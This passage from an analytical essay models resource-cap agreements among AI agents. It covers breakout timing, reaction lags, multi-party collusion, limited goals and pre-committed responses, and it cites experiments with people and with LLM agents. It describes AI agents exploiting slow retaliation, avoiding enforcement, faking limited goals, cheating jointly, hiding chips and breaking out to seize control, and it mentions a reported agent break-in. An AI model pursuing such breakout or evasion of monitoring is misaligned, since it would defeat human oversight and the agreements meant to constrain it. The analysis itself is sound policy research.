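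The formula depends only on r multiplied by τ, so agents that react a thousand times faster but look only a thousandth as far ahead are no more likely to cooperate.

The formula also assumes that a response can take the gain away. In Gan's game, a late response can't, because a successful breakout is permanent. If breakout time is shorter than the reaction lag, the cheat gets T forever, which beats C at any discount rate. Patience no longer helps, since a patient agent also values a permanent win more. A slightly faster response may not help either. If breakout takes eight days, cutting the response from ten days to nine achieves nothing, but cutting it to seven can save the agreement.

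In a one-round game where a response may not arrive in time, the chance that it does affects deterrence in the same way as patience does in a repeated game. With Gan's payoffs, deterring cheating in the repeated game requires that a payoff arriving after the lag keep at least 32% of its value. In the one-round game, the cheat must face at least a 32% chance of a timely response.

### Reaction speed in experiments with people

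In *A Continuous Dilemma*, Friedman and Oprea (2012) tested how reaction speed affects cooperation among students at the University of California, Santa Cruz. Pairs played a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each game lasted 60 seconds, and then players changed partners. In one version, players could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment and saw the other's choice at once. In another, the minute had eight 7.5-second rounds, and players learned the other's choice only at the end of each round. In the third, they made one choice for the whole minute.

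Mutual cooperation paid 10 points, and a player who cooperated against a defector got nothing. The other two payoffs varied. The table gives the median share of time that pairs spent in mutual cooperation, once they had some experience:

| Payoff for defecting alone | Payoff if both defect | Free switching | Eight rounds | One choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 | 93% | 75% | 0% |
| 18 | 4 | 89% | 50% | 0% |
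| 14 | 8 | 91% | 0% | 0% |
| 18 | 8 | 81% | 0% | 0% |
| All games | | 89% | 25% | 0% |

Players who could switch freely typically answered a defection in 0.6 seconds. Most defections before the last ten seconds were brief, and in 85% of these cases the pair resumed cooperating. In further sessions, Friedman and Oprea divided the minute into two to 60 rounds. Cooperation never became established with two or four rounds, rose almost linearly as the rounds got shorter, and came close to the free-switching level with one-second rounds.

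Standard theory predicts that cooperation collapses when everyone knows when the game will end. Each player wants to defect just before the other does, and this reasoning leads back to the first second. Friedman and Oprea explain why it didn't happen. A player who goes on cooperating until the other defects loses at most this much compared with the best possible timing:

(payoff for defecting alone + payoff if both defect − 10) × reaction lag

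In the second row of the table, the loss is 12 times the lag, where the lag is a fraction of the whole game. Out of the 10 points available from cooperating, the loss is 0.12 points with a lag of 1% of the game and 1.5 points with a lag of an eighth. A party that reacts fast therefore loses little by waiting to see what happens. In a breakout, by contrast, a party that reacts too late can lose everything.

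Bigoni and colleagues repeated the 60-second game with students in Bologna and found almost the same result, a median of 91% among experienced players. In shorter games, the median over all games was 79% when players knew the game would last 20 seconds, but only 47% when it could end at any moment and lasted 20 seconds on average. Bigoni and colleagues think cooperation is worthwhile less often in very short games, so players who can't predict the length take longer to learn its benefits. AI agents that learned in a similar way might have the same trouble if their encounters were short and unpredictable in length.

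In these experiments, players could reverse a move almost immediately, and no lead was permanent. Friedman and Oprea did not test noticeable delays in carrying out a switch, or periods in which a player can't switch back, leaving them to later studies. A cap on chips or factories would involve both. The results are good evidence that speed helps when cheating brings a steady gain, but they are weak evidence about a race that one side can win outright.

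### Reaction speed in experiments with AI agents

Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata (2026), in *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays*, ran a similar game between AI agents and believe they were the first to study delay in this way. Two copies of the same model, either GPT-5-mini or Claude Sonnet 4 (both from 2025), chose every second for a simulated minute whether to cooperate or defect. When an agent changed its choice, the change took effect and became visible to the other agent only after a delay of up to 20 seconds. The agents knew about the delay but were instructed only to maximise their own reward.

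Both models cooperated most with no delay. With delays of five or ten seconds, they began to exploit each other's slow replies, although nobody had suggested it. One agent took the lack of retaliation as a sign of the other's patience and defected. With delays of 15 or 20 seconds, cooperation partly recovered. Nishimoto and colleagues think this is because slow retaliation also breaks up the chains in which one defection provokes the next. A simple simulation reproduced the pattern. Its agents mostly copied the opponent's last move, but the longer the delay, the more often they defected instead.

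The drop at short delays fits the results with people. The recovery is weaker evidence, because a 20-second delay leaves time for at most three reactions in a minute. Each condition had only ten trials, and all the agents had the same assigned personality, which was very agreeable but neither conscientious nor calm. The agents also had equal delays, whereas in a real agreement some would be slower than others. Nishimoto and colleagues propose moving the servers between agents so that all can communicate equally fast.

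Quick reactions deter only if agents do react, and other experiments suggest they may not. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), agents could pay to punish others in a game about contributing tokens. The option to punish raises last-round contributions by about 12 tokens when people play this game, but it lowered them by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens among the AI agents. The agents often punished the most conspicuous contributor, and being punished by another agent in one round had almost no effect on whom they punished in the next.

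People also tend to cooperate more with a partner they will meet again. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), the language models as a group cooperated slightly less with a fixed opponent than with changing ones. Several cooperated nearly all the time in both settings, so the prospect of meeting an opponent again may have had no effect on their choices.

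Agents that calculate their advantage may prefer to avoid enforcement. *PAVE* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which agents chose between a group that punished free-riders and one that did not. Agents built on GPT-4o joined the group with punishment and cooperated, while agents trained to reason at length joined the group without punishment and exploited it. *PAVE* also notes that none of the studies it reviews withdrew enforcement partway through to see whether agents would keep complying.

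None of these experiments lets an agent hide what it owns, build up resources or gain a permanent lead. They therefore leave untested whether AI agents would comply with a resource cap and whether they would respond to a breakout in time.

### Nine parties instead of two

With more parties, one violator has further to go before it can overpower the rest. Suppose N equal parties hold one unit each, and one of them starts doubling its capacity while the others stay at the cap. It matches all the others combined after this many doublings:

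log₂(N − 1)

With nine parties, the violator must double its capacity three times to grow from one unit to the eight it needs. If capacity doubles once a year, the other eight parties have three years to respond.

If the other eight agents all respond by growing at the same speed after one doubling time, the violator has two units when they start and stays twice the size of each of them. Its share of the total rises from 11% to 20% and then stops. Three responders would be enough, because if they start growing after one doubling, they will together always be larger than the violator. But if each agent expects three others to take on the burden, none may act. Even if the response succeeds, the violator and the responders all keep growing, so the cap no longer holds.

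Adding parties increases safety slowly. Going from nine parties to 17 adds only one more doubling but raises the number of pairs that might need to watch each other from 36 to 136.

Parties can also cheat together. Three of the nine would match the other six after one doubling, and four would match the other five after about a third of a doubling, or about four months at one doubling a year. Joint cheating may be a greater danger among AI agents than among states, because many agents could be copies of one model and might reach the same decision at the same moment. Hundreds of agents already acted together in the Hugging Face break-in. Counting copies of one model as a single party would give a more cautious estimate of breakout time.

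Members of larger groups also find it harder to trust each other. Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, ran free-switching games in groups of two to nine people. They kept the payoffs for universal cooperation, universal defection and a lone cheat the same for every group size, so cheating alone was no more tempting in a large group. Average cooperation still fell from 57% in pairs to 13% in groups of nine.

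Their explanation is that cooperating gets riskier as the group grows. Suppose each player cooperates until anyone defects, and thinks each of the others is 50% likely to do the same. The chance that everyone else cooperates is then 50% in a pair, but one in 256 in a group of nine. With the first of their three sets of payoffs, cooperating is the better bet in a pair if a payoff delayed by one reaction lag keeps at least 67% of its value, and in a group of nine if it keeps at least 99.6%. At the same discount rate, nine agents would have to react about 100 times as fast as two.

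This result depends on a single defection ending cooperation for the whole group. Players in the larger groups saw how many others were cooperating but not who had defected, so they could not punish only the defector. Monitoring that identifies the violator would let the others shut off its chips and continue the agreement among themselves.

Martínez-Martínez and Normann also found that people cooperated much less when they could choose any level between full cooperation and full defection. Agents have the same range of choices under a cap that is enforced only against large violations.

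### Agents with limited goals

An agent that wants only a limited amount of compute or energy should find a breakout less tempting. Temptation is the gain from an unanswered breakout divided by the gain from cooperation, with both gains measured from the race payoff:

(T − R) / (C − R)

If the ratio is below 1, cheating does not pay even when nobody responds. It is 1.47 in Gan's main example, where control is worth 4. Gan's formulas give the following results when only the value of control changes:

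| Value of control | Temptation | Chance of a timely response needed to deter | Would the victim respond by racing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | None | No |
| 2.5 | 1.14 | 12% | No |
| 3 | 1.26 | 21% | Yes |
| 4 | 1.47 | 32% | Yes |
| 20 | 2.62 | 62% | Yes |

An agent is tempted to break out when it values control at more than 2, but the victim responds only when it values control at more than 2.67. Between these values, each agent would cheat to gain control but would not risk a race over it. No amount of monitoring would then deter cheating, so goals that are only somewhat limited can be worse for the agreement than ambitious ones.

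This problem disappears if an agent cares a lot about having enough and little about having more. Suppose control is still worth 4, but half of it gives an agent 70% of that value instead of 50%. Cooperation is then worth 3.22 and a breakout 3.2, so the agent no longer gains by breaking out. It would still defend its half, because racing is worth 1.48 to it and waiting while the other agent wins is worth 0.6.

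However, fear can make even this agent break out. If it pauses while the other cheats, it loses its share, so a small suspicion may be enough to make it move first. Without monitoring, the agent that values half of control at 70% of full control does better by breaking out once it thinks the other is more than 2% likely to do so. If it valued half of control as highly as full control, the threshold would be 41%. An agent also can't easily tell whether the others' goals are limited, and one with unlimited goals has a strong reason to pretend that they are limited.

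Monitoring reduces this fear. If any breakout has a 90% chance of meeting a timely response, the same agent keeps to the cap until it thinks the other is 95% likely to cheat. Limited goals are therefore a good reason to expect that agents would accept a cap, but they give little reason to rely on it without monitoring. Monitoring would help such agents mainly by reassuring them that they don't have to strike first.

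### Responses built into an agent's design

Agents might also commit to a response in advance by building it into their code. Moshe Tennenholtz showed in *Program Equilibrium* (2004) how this could work when each player submits a program that can read the other's program. A program can cooperate if the other is an exact copy of itself and defect otherwise. Two copies then cooperate even in a game they play only once, because if one player changes its program to cheat, the other's program defects immediately.

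Building a rule into the cap, such as "stop renewing a violator's licences after a confirmed finding", would remove the decision delay. It would also make the threat believable, because the victim could no longer decide to wait. If a breakout takes three weeks and acting takes one, a decision made in advance leaves two weeks for detection. At Gan's costs, deterring a breakout within that window would still take about 15 times as much monitoring as the parties would pay for.

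The rule does not speed up detection or the physical parts of a response. It also works only if the others can check that the program they inspected is the one running, and that no second program is running on hidden chips. A modern AI model is particularly hard to inspect because nobody can read its weights the way they can read ordinary code. A short, separate program that controls only the licences would be much easier to check, but the agents would have to be unable to change or bypass it.
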